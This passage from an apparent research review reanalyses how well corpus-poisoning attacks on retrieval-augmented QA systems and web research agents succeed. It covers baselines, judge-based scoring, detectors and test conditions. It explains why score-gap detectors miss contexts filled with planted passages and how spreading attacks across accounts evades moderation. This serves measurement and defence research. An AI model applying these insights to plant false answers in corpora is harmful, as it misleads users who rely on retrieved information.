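|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 17 | 60 | 96 | 43 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 8 | 57 | 95 | 49 | 87 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 19 | 80 | 100 | 61 | 81 |
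| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 2 | 64 | 92 | 62 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 5 | 72 | 98 | 67 | 93 |

With five planted passages, the counts run from 92 to 100, as high as in 2024. The passages misled the larger Llama model about as often as the smaller one.

### The score with nothing planted

Without planted passages, Mistral-7B's answers contained the target for 19 of the 100 HotpotQA questions, so a success rate of 100% on that set is a rise of 81 points. On Natural Questions the baseline was 5%, so a success rate of 98% is a rise of 93 points.

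Subtracting the clean baseline changes which question set looks more vulnerable. Llama-3-8B gave the target answer slightly more often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions (96 against 92), but the rise over the baseline was 11 points larger on Natural Questions. Mistral-7B shows the same reversal.

Subtracting the baseline isn't the only reasonable correction. Let *c* be 1 if the clean answer to a question contains the target and 0 if not, and let *p* be the same for the poisoned answer. The rise in the rate is then

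$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - c_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-c_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i(1-p_i)$$

The first term on the right is the share of questions the attack newly turned to the target answer, and the second is the share that moved away from that answer. For Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA with one planted passage, 46 questions turned to the target and 3 moved away, a net rise of 43. With five planted passages, 79 turned and none moved away.

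Those 79 came from the 83 questions whose clean answer didn't contain the target, so the attack succeeded on 95% of those questions. For Natural Questions, it succeeded on 90 of 98, or 92%. These rates are almost identical to the raw rates of 96% and 92%. The baseline therefore matters a lot when estimating how many answers the attacker changed, but very little when estimating how likely the attack is to work on a question whose clean answer didn't already contain the target.

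*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) corrects for the clean baseline in its definition of success. In its tests of an attack meant to make a system reply "Yes" to every question, a question counts as a success only if the system replies "Yes" with the poisoned corpus but not with the clean one. The correction is necessary because the right answer to many questions is "yes" anyway.

Dahal and Xiong don't give a cause for the clean baseline, so any explanation is an inference. The questions alone can't explain it, because the baseline on HotpotQA was only 1% with PaLM 2 in 2024, probably on the same questions. Chance is a poor explanation too, because the 95% intervals for 1 in 100 (0% to 5%) and 17 in 100 (11% to 26%) don't overlap. The generator, its instructions or the length of its answers must contribute.

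HotpotQA gives a generator more opportunities to produce the target string by accident, because some of its questions offer the target answer as one of two choices. Under substring matching, even an answer that discusses both choices and picks the right one counts as a success for the attacker. Very short targets can also match inside other words. If the target answer to a yes/no question is "no", the reply "I don't know" counts as a success because "know" contains "no".

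Longer answers also seem to raise the baseline. The defense TrustRAG filters suspicious passages, then has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and its own knowledge. Its answers are long, with a median of 170.5 words on a separate set of clean questions. With no passages planted, TrustRAG raised the number of answers containing the attacker's target answer from 17 to 29 on HotpotQA and from 2 to 11 on Natural Questions. Since there was no attack, many of the additional answers probably mention the target in passing or are ordinary mistakes.

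### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong then had GPT-4o-mini score the same saved answers. They gave it the question, the target answer, the accepted correct answers and the system's reply, but left out which defense was used and whether the corpus was poisoned. The model labeled whether the reply endorsed the target answer, and it could choose "uncertain".

When asked for the lead singer of Staind, the system named Mike Mushok, the target answer, and the response was labeled an endorsement. When asked which festival in Jharkhand is associated with cattle worship, it answered "Govatsa Dwadashi". The correct answer is Sohrai and the target was Pongal, so the system was wrong but the attack failed.

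The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B without a defense, out of 100 questions each.

| Question set | Planted | Contains the target | Judge: endorses | Judge: uncertain | Endorses or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 35 | 9 | 44 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 77 | 10 | 87 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 42 | 11 | 53 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 59 | 25 | 84 |

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the judge's count is 25 points below the substring count. With five, the gap narrows to 19 points on HotpotQA but widens from 22 points to 33 on Natural Questions. Much of the 33-point gap comes from the 25 answers the judge labeled uncertain. If every uncertain answer were a real success, the gap at five passages would be 9 points on HotpotQA and 8 on Natural Questions.

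Even if "uncertain" answers count as endorsements, some answers contained the target without endorsing it. On HotpotQA, 96 answers contained the target but only 87 were labeled "endorses" or "uncertain", so at least 9 of the 96 did not endorse it. On Natural Questions, at least 8 of 92 did not. Some of the 2024 passages set their claims in an invented world, which may cause some of this hedging.

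The judge's rates were 59% and 77%, while substring matching gave 92% and 96% for the same answers. The judge's rates are close to the 62% and 81% that RAG Security Bench reported on the same two question sets, also with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The scoring rule may therefore explain much more of the benchmark's lower rates than the 2024 human check suggested, although the benchmark may have used a different generator and its judge had different instructions.

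Human readers have found smaller gaps. The 2024 hand check lowered the average by only about two points, and when Chen, Yang and colleagues checked Llama-3-8B, the generator used here, their hand count was higher than the substring count. The 59% therefore probably underestimates how often a person would say the attack had worked. The true figure may be nearer to the 84% that includes the uncertain answers.

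Dahal and Xiong's tables give endorsement counts only for poisoned retrieval, so the two corrections can't be combined exactly. On HotpotQA with five planted passages, the judge counted 77 endorsements. The rise would be 60 points if the judge had also counted all 17 clean hits as endorsements, and 77 points if it had counted none. On Natural Questions the range is narrower, from 57 to 59 points, because the baseline is low. Adding the uncertain answers would raise all of these figures.

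### The size of the gap depends on the system

Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct a substring rate, because the gap between that rate and the judge's rate depends on how a system writes its answers. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG and the undefended system each gave 60 answers that contained the target, but the judge counted 35 endorsements without the defense and 11 with it.

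Although both totals are 60, TrustRAG removed the target from 20 answers and added it to 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers. In 16 of the 20 removals, the undefended answer endorsed the target and the defended one did not. The defended answer endorsed the target in only 6 of the 20 additions. In the other 14, it mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the planted claim.

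Substring matching can also understate a change. Another defense added a prompt instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, this instruction raised the number of endorsements of the false answer from 35 to 61, but the substring count only from 60 to 72, less than half as much.

### How reliable the judge is

To check the judge, Dahal and Xiong labeled 100 answers themselves without knowing which model, defense or retrieval condition had produced them. Five had no target answer defined. The judge labeled 26 of the other 95 uncertain and agreed with the human label on 64 of the remaining 69, or 93%.

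They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. For the 69 answers, kappa is 0.74, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%. Most of the labels must therefore have been the same, so the observed agreement of 93% is less impressive than it sounds.

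Dahal and Xiong also deliberately made the sample harder than average by including many answers where the label had changed between conditions or the judge was uncertain. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary answers.

Two other studies tested LLM judges on easier samples. For *ToxicRAG* (2026), three researchers labeled 100 answers from each of the three standard question sets. The judge agreed with the majority label on 96 answers for Natural Questions, 93 for HotpotQA and 96 for MS MARCO. Its errors partly cancelled, so the attack success rates based on its labels were within three points of the human rates on every set (71% against 73%, 78% against 75%, and 54% against 54%). *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) counts a success only when the judge finds that the answer accepts the target. In a manual review of 150 random judgments from that study, 98% were correct.

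Both results suggest that a model judge with no "uncertain" option can come close to a human count, at least on the answers the two studies sampled. Neither result applies directly to Dahal and Xiong's counts, because the judges had different instructions and *ToxicRAG*'s judge had to choose between success and failure.

Dahal and Xiong's judge was much worse at deciding whether an answer was correct. It agreed with the human label on 50 of the 68 answers where it gave a definite verdict, with a kappa of 0.40. In a separate test on 200 clean HotpotQA questions without a defense, it gave no definite verdict on 80 answers and marked 87 of the other 120 correct. The study therefore shows how often planted passages produced the target answer, but gives little information about how many correct answers they replaced.

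String rules also miss some successful attacks. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes two ways this happens under strict ASR, which rejects any answer that contains the correct one. A hedged answer that gives both the correct and false answers counts as a failed attack, even though the user sees the attacker's false answer. An attack also can never count as successful if its target answer contains the correct one. In one case, the correct answer was "midpiece" and the target was a longer phrase that included the word. The system endorsed the longer phrase as an updated view, but strict ASR counted this as a successful defense.

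Substring matching can also undercount successes. In the one-passage test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the judge and the hand count both gave higher rates than substring matching on MS MARCO. A stricter definition of endorsement usually lowers the success rate, but better recognition of paraphrases raises it, and an LLM judge changes both at once.

### Removing the planted passages

An answer can contain the target even if the planted passages didn't cause it. To identify these cases, Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passages from the context, kept the remaining passages in the same order without retrieving replacements, and had the model answer again. They scored these tests by substring matching.

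| Llama-3-8B, top five passages | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer contains the target | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Contains it only after planting | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Loses it again after removal | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| One planted passage alone produces it | 57 of 60 | 96 of 96 | 60 of 64 | 91 of 92 |

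Removing the planted passages eliminated nearly all the new successes. On HotpotQA with five planted passages, every context consisted entirely of planted text, so removing it left the model with no passages. Its answer still contained the target in 5 of the 79 cases. In those cases the model must have produced the target from the question or its own training, which also fits the high clean baseline on that set.

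In the last test, the model received one planted passage at a time and nothing else. For all 96 successes on HotpotQA with five planted passages, at least one of the five produced the target answer by itself. The same was true of all 95 successes with the larger Llama model, and of at least 94% of successes with Mistral-7B in every setting.

This result is partly built into the attack, because Zou and colleagues screened each false statement in much the same way before planting it. The new finding is that the screening carries over to generators released later. The test also favors the attacker when there are five passages, because only one of them has to pass.

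The other four passages must still matter, since the success rate on HotpotQA rose from 60% with one planted passage to 96% with five. They probably help by displacing genuine passages and repeating the claim, rather than by supplying missing parts of an argument. The one-passage results support the idea that displacement helps. Of the 100 HotpotQA contexts, 22 retained none of the passages that annotators had marked as supporting the correct answer, and the attack succeeded on 19 of those contexts (86%). It succeeded on 31 of the 57 contexts that retained some of these passages (54%) and on 10 of the 21 that retained all of them (48%).

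Retrieving more passages had a similar effect. With five planted passages, raising the retrieval depth to ten lowered Llama-3-8B's count on HotpotQA from 96 to 78. With one planted passage, the count fell only from 60 to 59.

Dahal and Xiong also built an attack meant to work only alongside genuine evidence. Each planted passage supplied one part of a false conclusion, and a genuine passage in the corpus supplied the other. Of 311 HotpotQA candidates, 27 answers contained the target, compared with 10 when nothing was planted. Only 7 of the 27 needed both passages, and with the larger Llama model none did. At least in this form, an attack that needs the corpus to complete its argument is far weaker than one that states the false answer outright.

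### Detectors and a context made of planted text

Some defenses look for signs of poisoning in the retrieved passages before the generator answers. Dahal and Xiong tested six detectors, two of which use how much the passages' retrieval scores differ, measured as a gap or a spread. They set each detector's threshold on 500 clean questions so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of clean contexts. When a detector flags a context, the system declines to answer.

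| Generator and question set | Gap detector, one planted | Gap detector, five planted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

Each count is the number of successful attacks that the detector stopped. The spread detector did almost the same for Llama-3-8B, stopping 59 of 60 on HotpotQA with one planted passage and none of 96 with five. Allowing more false alarms didn't help much, since no detector stopped more than 4 of the 96 even with a threshold that flags 20% of clean contexts.

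A single planted passage repeats the question, so it scores far above the four genuine passages next to it. When all five passages repeat the question, they all score high, so the attacker has a higher success rate and leaves no gap for the detector to find. Dahal and Xiong ruled out two technical explanations by giving planted and genuine passages the same length limit and by switching to cosine similarity. Under both changes, the gap detector still stopped nearly every otherwise successful attack with one planted passage and none with five.

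However, a context full of planted text differs detectably from a clean one. Another detector uses the lowest retrieval score among the five passages. With five planted passages, its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned context as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.000, where 0.5 is chance. It separated the two kinds of context almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because the lowest score in a poisoned context was higher than in practically any clean one.

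Dahal and Xiong didn't reverse the rule, because choosing its direction after seeing the attack would tune the detector to that attack. A detector that flags unusually high scores would probably stop most attacks in the standard test. It would need separate testing on questions that genuine pages, such as those on a help site, repeat almost word for word, and against planted passages that don't copy the question.

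## Corpus size, question sets and conditions that later studies share

Papers that rerun the 2024 attack usually describe their corpora as millions of passages, but that figure can be the size of the public dataset rather than of the collection the researchers searched. Several reruns also tested the same hundred questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across different questions would be.

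### How millions of passages become 115

Each of the three question sets comes with a file of relevance labels, called qrels (short for query relevance judgments), that pairs each question with the passages annotators marked as relevant. Researchers normally use these labels to score a retriever by searching the whole corpus and counting how many of the labeled passages it returns.

A researcher can also use the same file to build a smaller index by drawing 100 questions, looking up their labeled passages and indexing only those. This avoids embedding millions of passages, but it leaves out every passage that annotators did not link to one of the 100 questions.

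Lu, Li and colleagues used reduced corpora in the main experiments of *ToxicRAG*. They list the reduced and full sizes side by side and warn readers not to treat the results as retrieval over the full corpora. Each run added 100 planted passages, one per question, to a single shared index.

| Set | Full corpus | Clean passages indexed | Clean passages per question | Planted share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
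| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 115–127 | 1.2 | 44–47% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 200 | 2.0 | 33% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 9,139 | 91 | 1.1% |

The program didn't fix the random seed for one sampling step, so the runs drew different questions and the count for Natural Questions varies. The attacks that the paper compares may therefore have been tested on different questions.

The MS MARCO count is higher than the usual labels would give, since they mark about 1.1 passages per question and would produce an index of roughly 110 passages. The program may have used a denser set of labels, but the paper doesn't explain the figure.

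The small index makes the retrieval scores hard to interpret. For the 2024 attack on Natural Questions, planted passages filled 47% of the five retrieved slots. Only one passage was planted per question, so a question's own passage could fill at most one slot, or 20%. The rest had been planted for other questions and were retrieved because the index held little else.

Lu and colleagues also report that at least one planted passage reached the top five for every Natural Question. But planted passages made up nearly half of the index, so five passages picked at random would include a planted one about 95% of the time. On HotpotQA, a random pick would include one 87% of the time.

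### Which way a small corpus pushes the rate

Removing genuine passages can only lower the score a planted passage has to beat, so a smaller corpus never makes planted passages harder to retrieve and pushes the success rate up.

In the 2024 data, when Zou and colleagues filled all five slots with planted passages by hand, PaLM 2's rates were higher than in the full-corpus search by three points on Natural Questions, one on HotpotQA and eight on MS MARCO. A tiny corpus could have raised the rates in the standard test by roughly that much at most, so the ninety percent figure would change little with corpus size.

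With one planted passage, a small corpus can also lower the rate. Genuine passages that state the correct answer face less competition too, so they are more likely to be retrieved, and one planted passage can't displace them all. In Dahal and Xiong's one-passage test on HotpotQA, the attack did worst when the context kept all the supporting passages, which would happen for nearly every question with an index built from labeled passages.

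The *ToxicRAG* results fit this, though they don't prove it. With one planted passage, the 2024 attack succeeded on 30% to 46% of Natural Questions and 22% to 46% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the generator. Most one-passage rates from other studies are higher. But Lu and colleagues used a different retriever, and they counted an attack as successful only if the model hadn't already given the target answer without the planted passage. Either difference could explain the lower rates. Because these results are for one planted passage, they are not evidence for or against the ninety percent figure.

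Lu and colleagues also tested corpus size directly, using HotpotQA corpora of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 clean passages. Each corpus included the labeled passages, and the rest were chosen at random. The success rate of their own attack varied less with corpus size than that of a rival one-passage attack. They ran the test once per size and did not include the 2024 attack.

Even the largest of these corpora is a poor substitute for the full one. It contains about 1.9% of HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages, so a random sample of that size would include, on average, about one of the 50 unlabeled passages closest to a given question. Most of the other added passages would be unrelated to the question, and unrelated text rarely outranks a planted passage. A better test would add the passages most similar to each question first. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this in RAG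 Security Bench by adding passages with the correct answer, and the success rate fell sharply.

### Whether other studies searched everything

The table shows what five other studies report about their corpora. *ToxicRAG* is included for comparison.

The clearest examples of later studies that share these conditions are *Architecture Matters* (2026), which compares several kinds of RAG system under poisoning, and *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), which tests a defense. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces wrong answers back to the planted text that caused them.

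| Study | Corpus described | Did the researchers search all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Architecture Matters* | About 2.68 million passages (Natural Questions) | Yes, with an exact search |
| *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* | 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages | Yes, it names these as the corpus used |
| Jiao and colleagues | Full sizes of all three sets | No index size given, but probably yes |
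| *InceptionRAG* | Full sizes of all three sets | No index size given |
| Cui and Liu | Full sizes of Natural Questions and MS MARCO | No index size given |
| *ToxicRAG* | Full sizes of all three sets | No, between 115 and 9,139 clean passages |

In the three unclear cases, the researchers seem to have searched the whole corpus, and nothing in the papers suggests otherwise. But a table of dataset sizes doesn't show how much of the dataset was searched, and *ToxicRAG* has the same kind of table.

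Jiao and colleagues print an example that settles most of the doubt about how large a corpus they searched. For a question asking which county Macungie, Pennsylvania is in, the retriever returned five planted passages and five genuine ones. One genuine passage is an apartment listing, so the corpus must be MS MARCO, because the other two corpora come from Wikipedia. All five genuine passages concern Macungie or the neighboring township, but an index made from the usual labels would have about one passage on the town. They must therefore have searched a much larger collection, although one example can't show whether it was the full 8.8 million passages or a large sample.

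Cui and Liu's description of their setup omits the number of indexed passages, which matters most when a result is surprising. Under the black-box attack on Natural Questions, they found that Gemma repeated a planted answer for 95% of questions and GPT-5-mini for only 6%. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 93% of the time, which may well be how it treats doubtful sources. If both models received the same passages, the size of the index can't explain the gap between them. It could affect how often either had genuine evidence to fall back on, but readers can't judge that without the number of passages.

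### The same hundred questions

Zou and colleagues released their code and planted passages for their target questions, so later researchers can rerun the attack without writing new text, and some have.

Wang and colleagues used the same 100 questions per set and the released passages unchanged. Jiao and colleagues also used the released black-box passages unchanged. They report sampling 100 queries at random from each dataset, but a new random sample of 100 from HotpotQA's 7,405 test questions would share only one or two with the 2024 set. If the release covers only the 2024 target questions, they must have used essentially the same questions. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise from the generator but not from the choice of questions.

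Other reruns share less. Dahal and Xiong reused the code. Chen, Wei and colleagues reused the code but not the passages, and Chen, Yang and colleagues used new wrong answers. The rates of about 90% in *Divide and Doubt* therefore did not come from the particular text GPT-4 wrote for the first experiment, though they could still depend on the particular questions.

Reusing questions makes systems easier to compare, because any difference between two systems given identical questions and passages must come from the systems or from random variation. Several such studies are not separate confirmations of the rate, though, because a chance draw of easy questions would raise it in every rerun, as it would for the eight generators in 2024.

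A standard formula for repeated measurements shows how much this costs. Suppose *K* studies each test the same *n* questions, and let *ρ* be the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the questions themselves. The studies together are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Kn}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. If the question makes no difference (*ρ* = 0), five studies of 100 questions are worth 500. If a question that succumbs once always succumbs (*ρ* = 1), they are worth 100, the same as a single study. At *ρ* = 0.5 they are worth 167. For a true rate of 90%, the margin of error is then 4.6 points, compared with 2.6 for 500 independent questions and 5.9 for one study. The published totals don't reveal *ρ*, but researchers could estimate it by releasing the result for each question.

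The formula accounts only for random variation in sampling. A flaw in the shared material, such as a target answer that is also correct, would bias every rerun the same way. *Architecture Matters* started from all 3,452 Natural Questions test questions and used GPT-5-mini with web search to compare each target answer with the correct one. It dropped 229 questions because the target was also a valid answer, and flagged but kept another 110 where the two answers partly overlapped, as when a question asks for a list.

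That is at least 6.6% of the questions. If the 2024 set had the same share, six or seven of its 100 "successes" on Natural Questions could be correct answers. The true number is probably smaller, because a person checked the 2024 target answers and PaLM 2 gave the target for only 1% of questions without planted passages. Still, a target that differs from the reference answer can be true, and checking against the reference alone would miss this.

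Drawing new samples avoids both problems. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* draws 1,000 random questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. If the true rate is 90%, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points.

### Conditions that nearly all the tests share

Studies that differ in retriever, generator and scoring rule still have four conditions in common:

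- The questions are closed and factual, with one short answer.
- The attacker knows the exact wording of the question.
- The planted passages are already in the corpus when the user asks.
- The system ranks passages by their text alone, with no moderation and no weight for where a passage came from.

Comparing these studies can't show how much the conditions matter, because the conditions are the same in every study. Even if every study found a rate of 90%, the rate could be different for a system where one of the conditions doesn't hold.

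The score depends on closed questions, which have a single answer for the attacker to replace. A request for an overview of a medical treatment has no such answer, so the attacker's goal and the researcher's test would both need a new definition.

*InceptionRAG* criticizes the assumption that attackers know a question's exact wording, because attackers plant text before the user asks anything. Its attack therefore adds the question's main keywords to the planted text. But its passages also open with the target question, so its main results still depend partly on that assumption.

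The third condition would be the easiest to relax on paper. Lu and colleagues state that whether a real system would let an attacker add a document is outside the scope of their study, and most of the others simply assume it. The 2024 tests with a fixed mix of passages allow a rough estimate of what moderation would do on Natural Questions. Suppose moderators remove each planted passage with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and ordinary passages take the empty slots. Weighting PaLM 2's success rates for zero to five planted passages by the chance of each outcome gives

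$$\frac{1(0.01) + 5(0.48) + 10(0.76) + 10(0.84) + 5(0.90) + 1(1.00)}{32} \approx 0.75$$

Removing half of the planted passages would therefore lower the success rate only to about 75%, and removing four in five would lower it to about 40%. These figures change if removals are linked, for example because a moderator who finds one passage deletes everything from the same account. If moderators remove all five passages half of the time and none otherwise, the rate falls to about 50%. Attackers would do better by using separate accounts and sources, which the standard test can't show.

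The fourth condition probably matters most on the open web, where a search engine may rank established sites higher. It matters less for a company's internal documents, where the system may treat every file alike.

### Web research agents

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), a team at Cornell Tech, studied a setting without most of these conditions, but measured something different. For *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, they ran 176 questions through three open-source agents that search the web and write reports. They didn't post anything online. When a search returned a chosen page, such as a Reddit thread, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the snippet, the short extract that accompanies a search result. The planted words therefore didn't affect whether the search found the page. When the altered snippet reached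 the agent, 38% to 51% of reports mentioned the invented name. The abstract gives this range as a share of all reports, but it applies only to runs where the page came up. For the agent Co-STORM, the page came up in 61% of runs and the name appeared in 31% of all reports. The experiment doesn't test whether a real comment would survive moderation or be chosen for the snippet. Adding an invented restaurant to a list of real ones also differs from replacing a correct answer with a false one, so these rates can't be compared with the ninety percent figure. An attacker may not need to know the user's wording, though, because the same few pages came up for many related questions.
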